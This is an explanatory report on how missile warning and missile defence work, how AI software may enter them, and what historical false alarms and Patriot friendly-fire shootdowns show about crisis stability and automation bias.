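# AI in missile defence and early warning, and its effect on nuclear crises

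## How missile warning and missile defence work, and what crisis stability means

Missile defence is the attempt to find an attacking missile and destroy it before it lands. Early warning is the older task of detecting a missile attack with satellites and radars and reporting it, through command centres, to national leaders. The two share much of their equipment, and both rely on software to turn heat and radar readings into information people can act on. Armed forces now want to use artificial intelligence (AI) in the software that connects sensors to weapons. This software, the AI coordination layer, combines data, identifies threats and recommends or makes interception decisions. Its speed and errors matter most where nuclear weapons are involved, because leaders may have only minutes to judge whether an attack is real. The time available depends on the missile's flight time and on which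 sensor detects it and when.

### One missile from launch to impact

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range above 5,500 km. One fired from North Korea at Boston would travel about 11,000 km in about 40 minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists. The flight has three phases.

The boost phase is the three to five minutes when the rocket engines burn. Infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot exhaust within about a minute, and radars near the launch site may detect the rocket in that time too. The panel expects first detection about 45 seconds after launch for North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and about 30 seconds for its solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. Computers then need another 15 to 20 seconds to calculate where to send an interceptor. To stop the rocket in this phase, the interceptor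 must reach it within two to four minutes of launch, typically from 500 km away or more. The interceptor would therefore have to be launched almost automatically, because nobody would have time to check whether the object is an ICBM, some other missile or a spoof. The United States has considered putting such interceptors on drones, aircraft and satellites, but had fielded none as of early 2025.

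The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. The warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with the spent rocket stage, scraps of insulation and any decoys. The bright exhaust has gone, so radars take over. Large radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain build up a track of each object, which is a regularly updated estimate of its position and path. Two more radars, one on a floating platform and one in Alaska, try to tell the warhead from the other objects, a task called discrimination. This is the hardest part of the job because a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in a vacuum, and an attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon too.

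The main American homeland defence, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, also operates in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Each carries a kill vehicle, a small craft that steers itself into the target. The kill vehicle's infrared sensor detects the objects as points of light about a minute before the collision, but cannot resolve them until the last few seconds. To improve the odds, the defenders would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be the warhead, so the whole stock would cover roughly nine to eleven objects. They could instead shoot, check the result and shoot again. This would save interceptors but require sensors that can confirm a kill, and this approach has never been tested with the system. In 20 scripted intercept tests since 1999, the system hit its target 11 times.

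The terminal phase starts when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, at a height of about 100 km, and lasts less than a minute. Air resistance slows light decoys more than the warhead, so the defence can tell them apart more easily, but it has little time left to act. Interceptors therefore have to be based very close to whatever they protect. The US Army's THAAD system has a range of up to 200 km, but it was designed for slower, shorter-range missiles, and nobody has shown that it can stop an ICBM warhead.

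The phases do not add up exactly to 40 minutes because these are rounded figures for several routes. *Minuteman Trajectory Simulation* (2016) simulates an American ICBM flight with a similar trajectory, in which the warhead climbs to 886 nautical miles (about 1,640 km) and begins re-entry just over 35 minutes after launch.

### Shorter flights, and flights that are harder to follow

A submarine can launch from much closer. It can also fire its missile along a flattened path, or depressed trajectory, which is shorter than the usual high arc. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles on such a path could reach bomber bases up to about 2,000 km away in about the time bombers need to escape or ICBMs need to launch. Hitting hardened targets such as missile silos would require a manoeuvring warhead. The CIA (1982) had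 been more sceptical. It found no sign of a Soviet programme and thought the existing missiles would need extensive modification or a redesign. The best available source for flight times in minutes is a weak one, a message-board thread titled *How do submarine launched ballistic missiles fly when launched from "point blank" ranges?* A poster there cites a technical paper for 7 to 10 minutes on a flattened path, compared with about 15 for an ordinary submarine launch.

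A rocket lifts a hypersonic glider as it would a warhead, but the glider then flies through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can turn. Over intercontinental distances, gliders do little to cut warning time, although people often say they do, as the Bavarian research institute bidt does in *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider and a ballistic warhead on identical rockets. The glider covered its first 3,100 km in 10.1 minutes, then lost half its speed to air resistance over about 6,000 km of glide. It arrived somewhat sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc and later than one on a flattened path. At regional distances, flights are short in any case. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S.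 Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, the US military wants its own non-nuclear hypersonic missiles to strike from thousands of kilometres away in roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

A glider is less predictable than a ballistic warhead, whose landing point is fixed once it is coasting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that a defender would probably detect a glider's launch but could not predict its path, and so would struggle to identify the target or know where to aim an interceptor. The glider also flies so low that the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radar until it is a few hundred kilometres away. At 3 km a second, it covers the last 400 km in a little over two minutes. Tracy and Wright found, however, that its hot skin would stay bright enough for the older American warning satellites to detect for the first 19 minutes of a typical glide, and for the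 newer ones to detect for nearly all of it. Warning of a glider attack would therefore come early, but only from satellites.

### Two chains that share their sensors

Sensor data inform two separate decisions: whether to fire an interceptor and whether to use nuclear weapons. The second decision belongs to a head of state.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how the US missile warning chain worked under a 2011 rulebook of US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced it. Infrared satellites sent their readings to a ground station in Colorado, where crews and computers turned them into event reports. A missile warning centre checked the reports and compared them with other sources. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air and space warning command, then assessed whether North America was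 under attack. The assessment went to the president, the defence secretary and the Canadian government, among others.

Every step involves a trade-off between speed and avoiding false reports. According to the rulebook, the balance can be adjusted, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Strategic Command sets the balance differently for different users. It wants unambiguous warning of an attack on the American homeland. For troops within range of short-range missiles, it wants the fastest report possible and accepts more false ones, since a mistake means that soldiers take shelter unnecessarily. In peacetime, an operator in this regional system must take two separate actions to release a report, but the site commander may reduce that to one in a crisis or war.

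The interception chain starts from much of the same data and ends in a fire-control centre. There, operators and software form tracks, try to tell warheads from decoys, and choose which interceptors to fire at which incoming objects (weapon-target assignment). Command and control (C2) means the people, rules, software and communications used to direct forces, and each chain has its own. The standard distinction in interception is between a human in the loop, who must approve each engagement, and a human on the loop, who watches the system act by itself and can stop it. A boost-phase defence that must fire within seconds allows, at most, a human on the loop.

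Missile warning and missile defence use the same infrared satellites and some of the same radars. Upgraded radars in Greenland, California and Britain have two equally important primary missions, warning of attack on North America and supplying tracking data for interceptors. According to CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control*, some American warning radars date from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when they were used to warn of a Soviet attack, and engineers added the tracking function later. Sharing equipment saves money, but it also means that a technical fault or a bad software update can damage both systems at once.

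It also makes an attack on a sensor harder to interpret. The American Physical Society panel lists blinding a radar or satellite among the likely countermeasures to missile defence. But the country that loses the satellite may see this as an attempt to blind its nuclear warning before a first strike. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, makes this point about entangled systems. One of its examples is an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces.

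### Why one kind of sensor is not enough

In American practice, commanders treat an attack as confirmed only after two physically different kinds of sensor, usually infrared and radar, have detected it. This is called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect heat, and sunlight glinting off cloud can resemble a rocket plume, as the Soviet Union found in 1983. Radar detects reflected radio waves, so sunlight on cloud does not cause false alarms, though other things can. If each kind of sensor produced a convincing false attack one night in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, both would do so on the same night only one night in a million.

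Confirming an attack with a second sensor depends on the two sensors being unrelated. Two satellites watching the same launch from different angles give a better position, and Strategic Command wants such stereo coverage, but both detect heat, so the same physical effect could mislead both. Software can also make sensors less independent. Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one picture of each object, which helps interception because radar and infrared each provide clues about which object is the warhead. Confirmation, however, requires each sensor's finding to be independent of the others. If a satellite alert causes the software to accept a fainter radar echo than it otherwise would, the radar's agreement is partly a result of the satellite's report. An officer shown a single fused confidence score, with no record of what each sensor found alone, would not be able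 to see this.

The second confirmation also takes time. The first American missile-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice of an ICBM attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Satellites give notice within about a minute of launch. Unless a radar is near the launch site, the heat detected by satellites is the only evidence of an attack for much of the time between the satellite warning and the radar warning.

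### Three kinds of software

"AI" in this field covers three quite different things.

Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that engineers wrote in advance. A tracking program uses the laws of motion to predict where an object should be next, compares the prediction with the new reading, and corrects the track. In *Pentagon Seeks New AI Enabled Tech to Destroy Enemy ICBMs*, a Pentagon official told Warrior Maven that, in the satellite part of this process, a mathematical formula in a computer follows a heat source, and crews then start turning on radars. Such software doesn't need to learn anything to be very fast or to fire weapons without a person. When it fails, engineers can usually find the rule that was wrong for the circumstances.

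Machine learning instead fits a model to examples. Given enough labelled sensor data, a model could separate rocket plumes from glare, estimate a missile's type from its early acceleration, or score the objects in a midcourse cloud by how much they resemble a warhead. The American Physical Society panel acknowledges that machine learning, together with more and better sensors, might gain time in the boost phase by speeding up the trajectory estimate and the decision to fire. It says the improvement has not yet been quantified.

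Real examples for training a model are scarce. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack. The midcourse system has had only 20 intercept tests in 25 years, and when those tests included decoys, the designers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the target. Most training data must come from simulation, and the panel reports that existing simulations rest on threat models that intelligence agencies have not validated. An adversary will also choose decoys that are not in the training data. Chernavskikh and Palayer add the general weaknesses of learned systems: bias, brittleness, opacity, and vulnerability to inputs that an attacker has crafted to cause errors.

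Large language models, the third kind, work on text and increasingly on images and computer tools. They are better suited to staff work further up the chain of command, such as summarising intelligence, comparing reports and drafting options for a commander, than to computing an intercept point in 15 seconds, which older software already does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, called them too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Much stronger models have appeared since, which weakens the charge of brittleness more than the charge of opacity. He also raised a worry that applies however good the models are. A summary written with a language model, outside any nuclear system, can pass from office to office until it shapes a nuclear recommendation, and the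 leader who reads the recommendation may not know that a model was involved.

The person using any of these three kinds of software may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Time pressure makes it worse. In a fictional scenario published by War on the Rocks, a defence website, a warning officer has less than two minutes to evaluate an alert and report it. In that time, an officer can check whether the equipment is working and whether a second sensor has detected the same thing, but can hardly reproduce a trained model's analysis.

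### Launch on warning

The hurry comes from the fear that an enemy's first strike might destroy missiles in silos and bombers on runways, which sit at known locations. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands, so that the incoming warheads can't destroy them. The alternative is to absorb the nuclear attack and retaliate with the weapons that survive. The ability to do this is called a second-strike capability, and it usually depends on submarines at sea.

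To launch on warning, a country must fire its missiles before the incoming missile arrives, perhaps 30 minutes after its launch. Detection takes about one minute. Assessing the warning, waiting for a second sensor, briefing the leader, transmitting the order and launching from the silos take more. The leader has only the remaining time to decide. If a submarine fires the missile on a flattened path, there may be no time left.

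According to the National Security Archive (2019), the United States has had the option since the late 1970s, and successive presidents have kept it. It has drawn heavy criticism, including from inside government. One of the declassified documents is a critique by William Odom, then a White House adviser. Having the option does not commit a president to using it, and a president can wait. Analysts generally credit Russia with the option too. Its published nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists reliable data on a ballistic-missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could justify nuclear use.

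China appears to be moving in the same direction. In its 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon assessed that China uses large radars and infrared satellites so that it can launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike detonates, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. In a policy statement reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), China says only that it is improving its early warning and rapid response, which is consistent with such a posture but does not announce one.

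### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

*The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the American economist Thomas Schelling, gives the classic account of why such arrangements can be dangerous even between governments that do not want war. Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and may shoot first. The householder can see this, so he has a reason to shoot before the burglar does, and the burglar can see that too. Either might shoot without any wish to kill, because he believes the other might shoot out of the same fear.

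Crisis stability means that no side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears waiting. Fear of an attack gives a country reason to strike first only if going first is better than going second. If two countries could each destroy the other even after absorbing a full attack, suspicion would give neither a reason to hurry. The greater the advantage of striking first, the less suspicion it takes to prompt an attack. In discussing fast gliders, the Congressional Research Service describes the opposite, crisis instability, in which two sides with weapons that promptly destroy important targets may each believe they have to strike first, though neither had planned to.

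Arms-race stability, as distinct from crisis stability, means that neither side has a strong incentive to build more or newer weapons in response to the other. Arms races unfold over years and crises over hours, and either kind of stability can exist without the other. If both countries doubled their submarine fleets, they would be in an arms race, but each would be more confident that it could retaliate and so would feel less pressure to strike early. A treaty that froze two forces of vulnerable silo missiles would stop the race but leave the pressure to strike early. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026, and Russia could in theory add hundreds of warheads to missiles it already deploys, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

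Missile defence affects both arms races and crises. Its effect on arms races is fairly well documented. President Vladimir Putin has presented Russia's newer delivery systems as answers to American defences, and the American Physical Society panel thinks the planned growth in interceptors gives China a reason to enlarge its arsenal. The argument about crises concerns the second strike. A defence far too small to stop an intact arsenal might still stop the few missiles that survived a surprise attack, and the panel expected American interceptors to outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to be left. Such a defence might well fail, given the test record and the decoy problem. But military planners tend to assume the worst about the other side's weapons, so a government may fear losing its ability to retaliate long before the interceptors work reliably.

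Better warning can make a crisis more stable or less. Leaders who trust their sensors can dismiss a false alarm and need not act on rumour, and they could use the minutes that software saves in processing to check a warning. But fast, trusted warning also makes launch on warning more practical, and governments may use the saved minutes to launch sooner. A rival that knows this has to worry about the other side's false alarms as well as its intentions.

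## False nuclear alarms and the errors of Patriot's automatic mode

American warning crews routinely receive false indications of missile launches and dismiss nearly all of them at the first step. After two serious alarms in one week of June 1980, the Senate asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes how four command posts confer by telephone at three levels. Duty officers hold a missile display conference when a sensor detects something unusual. A threat assessment conference adds senior officers, who can order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference adds the president. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 reached the second level, and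 no alarm had ever reached the third.

The first of those four began on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

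### The training data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack crossed into the live warning display. Screens at NORAD's command centre in Colorado showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way; the National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles. The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

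The defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote the best early account for President Jimmy Carter, and Odom (1979) forwarded it to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, which is unsurprising because a good test scenario should look real. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the scenario had the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

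The officers came to doubt the warning because the sensor data did not match the display. SAC and the Pentagon received some of this data directly, as well as through NORAD's computers. Within a minute they could see that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and that the radars had found none of the 200 submarine missiles. Brown said that officers ruled the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says the test data ran for three minutes.

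The alarm got as far as a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Accounts conflict on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert. Brown told Carter that they did not. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes bomber crews boarding their aircraft and missile crews on the highest alert, and Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) also reports both forces on full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the records, but he was also defending his own department.

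Carter wrote on the memorandum that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Brzezinski's deputy complained that he could not tell from the memorandum what had happened. NORAD had been testing software on its warning computer, and the simulated attack moved from the test into the regular display in a way that nobody could later reproduce. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds.

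The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles.

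The cause was a 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a filler message to check that its lines to them were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater explained that the chip, in the equipment that prepared these messages, replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own staff could not see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

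Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real launch, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The randomness of the fault made the error easier to recognise. If the chip had sent the same plausible numbers to every post, the officers' only reason for doubt would have been that the sensors had detected nothing.

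The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, largely to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the conference triggered standard procedures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's airborne command post taxied into position for take-off before the Pentagon told it to hold.

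Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and got the same false warning of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines again, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that officers handled the alarm without escalating it to a threat assessment conference. In *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) told the secretary of state that each alarm had lasted about three minutes. He saw no serious risk of a mistaken launch, because the computer worked only like a burglar alarm and had no direct part in decisions to retaliate.

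Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the United States had come close to starting a nuclear war. They considered it prudent to start the bombers' engines, and senior leaders would have had to make many further decisions before any attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said the recent false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. The two views differ partly in which danger they count. An accidental American launch was unlikely, but Soviet officers might have detected the American precautions and taken precautions of their own. According to the National Security Archive, when reporters asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction at the time, an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

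There was an air of confusion after the officers decided that the data were false, and Senators Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that came just after a burst of bad data. An adversary could try to produce such a burst.

One famous story from this period is hard to date. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated this to November 1979, but Kimball, writing after more records were declassified, puts it in June 1980. Gates may have combined two incidents, because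 the hour fits June but the cause he gave, an exercise tape, fits November.

In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to use the episode to push for command posts and communications that could survive a large attack. The president could then respond when he chose, rather than in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

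On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow where Soviet officers monitored their warning satellites. According to Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, the system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight on clouds had produced infrared readings that the computer classified as rocket launches. An American ICBM would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet radars could not have confirmed it until late in its flight.

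In the familiar version, Petrov kept this error from leading to a nuclear war. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov knew the satellite system was new and relatively untested, and thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He decided that the alarm was probably false and did not report an attack, for which he was reprimanded. Kimball writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to Moscow at all, and quotes his reasoning that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Western media have told the story since 1993, according to *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an essay from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, on how much of the story is true.

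Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, believes Petrov's account of that night and thinks he made a good call under stress, but doubts that the call prevented a war. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, and that the country's geography made launch on warning more or less impossible anyway. The popular version of the story assumes that they were ready to launch on warning, as American leaders were. Early warning was meant to prompt a preliminary command that would ready the nuclear forces to retaliate. During the 1980s, the Soviet Union was working towards an option to launch surviving missiles while an attack was still in progress. Even under that plan, Podvig says, its leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

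Petrov was also far from the last person in the chain. Above him were the command centres of the warning army, the air defence forces and the General Staff. Once the computer had classified the signals as launches, it sent the alarm up the chain automatically, especially if it had detected more than one launch, so Petrov could not have kept it to himself. He contributed by telling his superiors that he thought the alarm was false. Podvig is certain that somebody in the command centres would have recognised the error. If nobody had, Podvig thinks the preliminary command is the most drastic step likely to have followed.

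This account is more convincing than the version in which Petrov alone saved the world, because it considers how the Soviet chain worked. The alarm was still dangerous. A preliminary command would have put Soviet forces on higher alert less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very poor. American intelligence might have noticed, and SAC had been quick to start its bombers' engines in 1980. Podvig himself says nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. There is no good evidence that the alarm reached the Soviet political leadership.

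The designers of the satellite system had been especially proud that computers rather than people assessed the signals. The defence minister later had what one semi-official Russian account calls a stern conversation with the chief designer.

### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

The 1995 alarm involved a real rocket, a large Black Brant that scientists launched from Norway's northern coast on 25 January to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews tracked it correctly, but its size and early path resembled those of a missile from an American submarine. Kimball writes that it looked like the first phase of an American nuclear attack. Such an attack could begin with a single missile, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could blind the radars before the main strike arrived. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would therefore have given little reason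 to dismiss this alarm.

Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the other three. President Boris Yeltsin said it led him to activate the portable command system through which a Russian president can authorise nuclear use. According to most accounts, he and his commanders had less than ten minutes to decide how to respond. They followed the rocket's track until they could see that it was heading out to sea, away from Russia. It is uncertain how seriously they took the alarm, because the account of Yeltsin's role rests largely on his later public statements.

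### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In each of the nuclear alarms, somebody had a reason to wait and other evidence to check, but crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system often had neither. Patriot fires from truck-mounted launchers at aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Its operators sit in a van and see each object only as a symbol on a screen. The computer chooses the symbol by comparing the object's speed, height and direction with stored criteria for each type of target. Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, or in automatic mode, with a human on the loop.

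During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Messmer cites these cases as evidence that errors can be lethal even with people in the loop.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. Such a missile flies down towards the radar, and the Tornado was descending roughly towards the battery. The battery's crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile and sent the standard electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code, but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide. Believing that they were the target, they fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

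A British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry, whose findings came out in 2004, blamed several factors. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The rules of engagement allowed the Patriot crew to fire in self-defence based on that classification, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew also lacked the wider picture of friendly air traffic because the battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed too, without the aircrew knowing.

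Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery's radar after the plane's instruments indicated that a hostile radar had locked on. Nobody was hurt, but Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft had now each mistakenly fired on the other.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. This time the computer had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the operators believed it was real. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official Paul Scharre, a battalion officer ordered the battery to ready its launchers but did not order it to fire. Scharre writes that the battery was in automatic mode, so once a launcher was ready, the computer fired at the supposed missile.

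The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. It found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft had worked poorly, that batteries lacked a shared view of the airspace, and that the system was too automatic. The designers had built Patriot for heavy missile attacks, in which people would react too slowly. In Iraq it faced only a handful of ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Settings that might suit a mass attack were badly wrong for airspace full of friendly aircraft. The panel wanted operators to have more control, and new software, displays and training to make that possible.

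### Friendly fire in the 2026 Iran war

In another friendly-fire incident, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern Time, during an Iranian attack by aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, according to the US Central Command (CENTCOM) statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the three losses as friendly fire.

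The shootdown is therefore well established, but there is no comparable evidence that automation played any part, so it would be wrong to treat Kuwait as a repeat of 2003. The conditions were similar, though, with friendly aircraft, drones and ballistic missiles in the same airspace and very little time to tell them apart.

An American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December is a different kind of case because no ground-based battery was involved. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

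### Which errors software could have caught

The June 1980 failure was the easiest to fix, and the fix needed no AI. A program that compared each outgoing message with the data behind it would have caught the stray 2s at once. GAO blamed the lack of such checks, and NORAD added them afterwards. NORAD also gave its staff a display of outgoing warnings and replaced the filler message with one that could not be mistaken for an attack. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

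More intelligent software would have done little to prevent the false alarm of November 1979. The simulated attack looked real because people had designed it that way, and a machine-learning model trained on similar simulations might well have rated it highly convincing. NORAD lacked a barrier between test data and live data, which it later got with a separate $16 million test centre. GAO considered both the 1979 and 1980 failures preventable, but it did not think anyone could build a system to cover every exception. In testimony four years later, GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

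Better classification might have helped in 1983 if the engineers had had enough examples of sunlit cloud seen from those satellites' orbits. Without them, a learned model could have made the same error. Petrov doubted the alarm because he knew the system was new and because the reported attack did not fit his idea of how a war would start. In 1995 the radar worked correctly, but its operators lacked Norway's letter announcing the launch. Linking a database of announced launches to the warning display would have helped more than any improvement in the tracking software.

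The causes of Patriot's failures were more mixed. Engineers could have narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile, and software that combined tracks from several batteries might have shown that the reported ballistic missile did not exist. But a computer cannot use a friendly aircraft's identification code if the aircraft's transponder is broken, or flight data from a network the battery is not connected to. Training made these gaps more dangerous by teaching crews to trust the symbol on their display when they had least reason to. Later experiments have tested this kind of automation bias directly.

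In 1979 and 1980, SAC and Pentagon officers could see the raw warnings from satellites and radars without going through the computer that had failed. An AI coordination layer that gave every command post the same fused picture would remove that check unless its designers kept the separate feeds.

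## How American sensors use AI to detect, track and identify missiles

A missile may appear as a single bright pixel in a warning satellite's infrared images. Software must separate that pixel from sunlit cloud and electronic noise, link it to pixels in later images and work out the missile's path. After the engines stop, the software must also pick out the warhead from the objects around it. Engineers have conventional algorithms for all these steps, but American defence agencies now want machine learning for most of them. Public records contain many more requests for machine learning than evidence of its use.

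### The satellites and their ground software

American warning satellites have mostly operated in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch one region constantly. The first constellation, the Defense Support Program, dates from 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the program's last two satellites in September 2026. The Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) now provides most of the warning. Its more sensitive successor, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (OPIR), is behind schedule. *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the Space Force had postponed the first launch to March 2026 at the earliest. In October 2026, the Space Force was still preparing to field its new systems.

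The larger change is in low orbit. The Space Development Agency (SDA), part of the Space Force, plans at least 300 to 500 small satellites about 1,000 km up, at a cost of nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029, according to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). Some carry infrared sensors, and others relay data by laser. A sensor in low orbit can detect dimmer objects, such as gliders, and the loss of one satellite among hundreds matters less. But each satellite can observe a given area for only about ten minutes at a time and needs replacing after about five years.

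The Space Development Agency (SDA) buys the satellites in batches called tranches. It ordered 72 tracking satellites for the third tranche (Space Development Agency, 2025), and the U.S. Space Force's *Golden Dome for America* lists an order for 36 more in July 2026. Golden Dome is the planned missile defence of the whole United States.

| System | Orbit | Satellites | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
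| Defense Support Program | Geosynchronous | 23 launched | Retired |
| SBIRS | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10, counting sensors on other satellites | In use |
| Next-Generation OPIR | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 4 | Not yet in service |
| Resilient Missile Warning and Tracking | Medium | 24 to 36 | In development |
| SDA demonstration tranche | Low | 8 tracking | Used for demonstrations |
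| SDA Tranche 1 | Low | 32 tracking | Awaiting launch |
| SDA Tranches 2 and 3 | Low | 54 and 108 tracking | On order |

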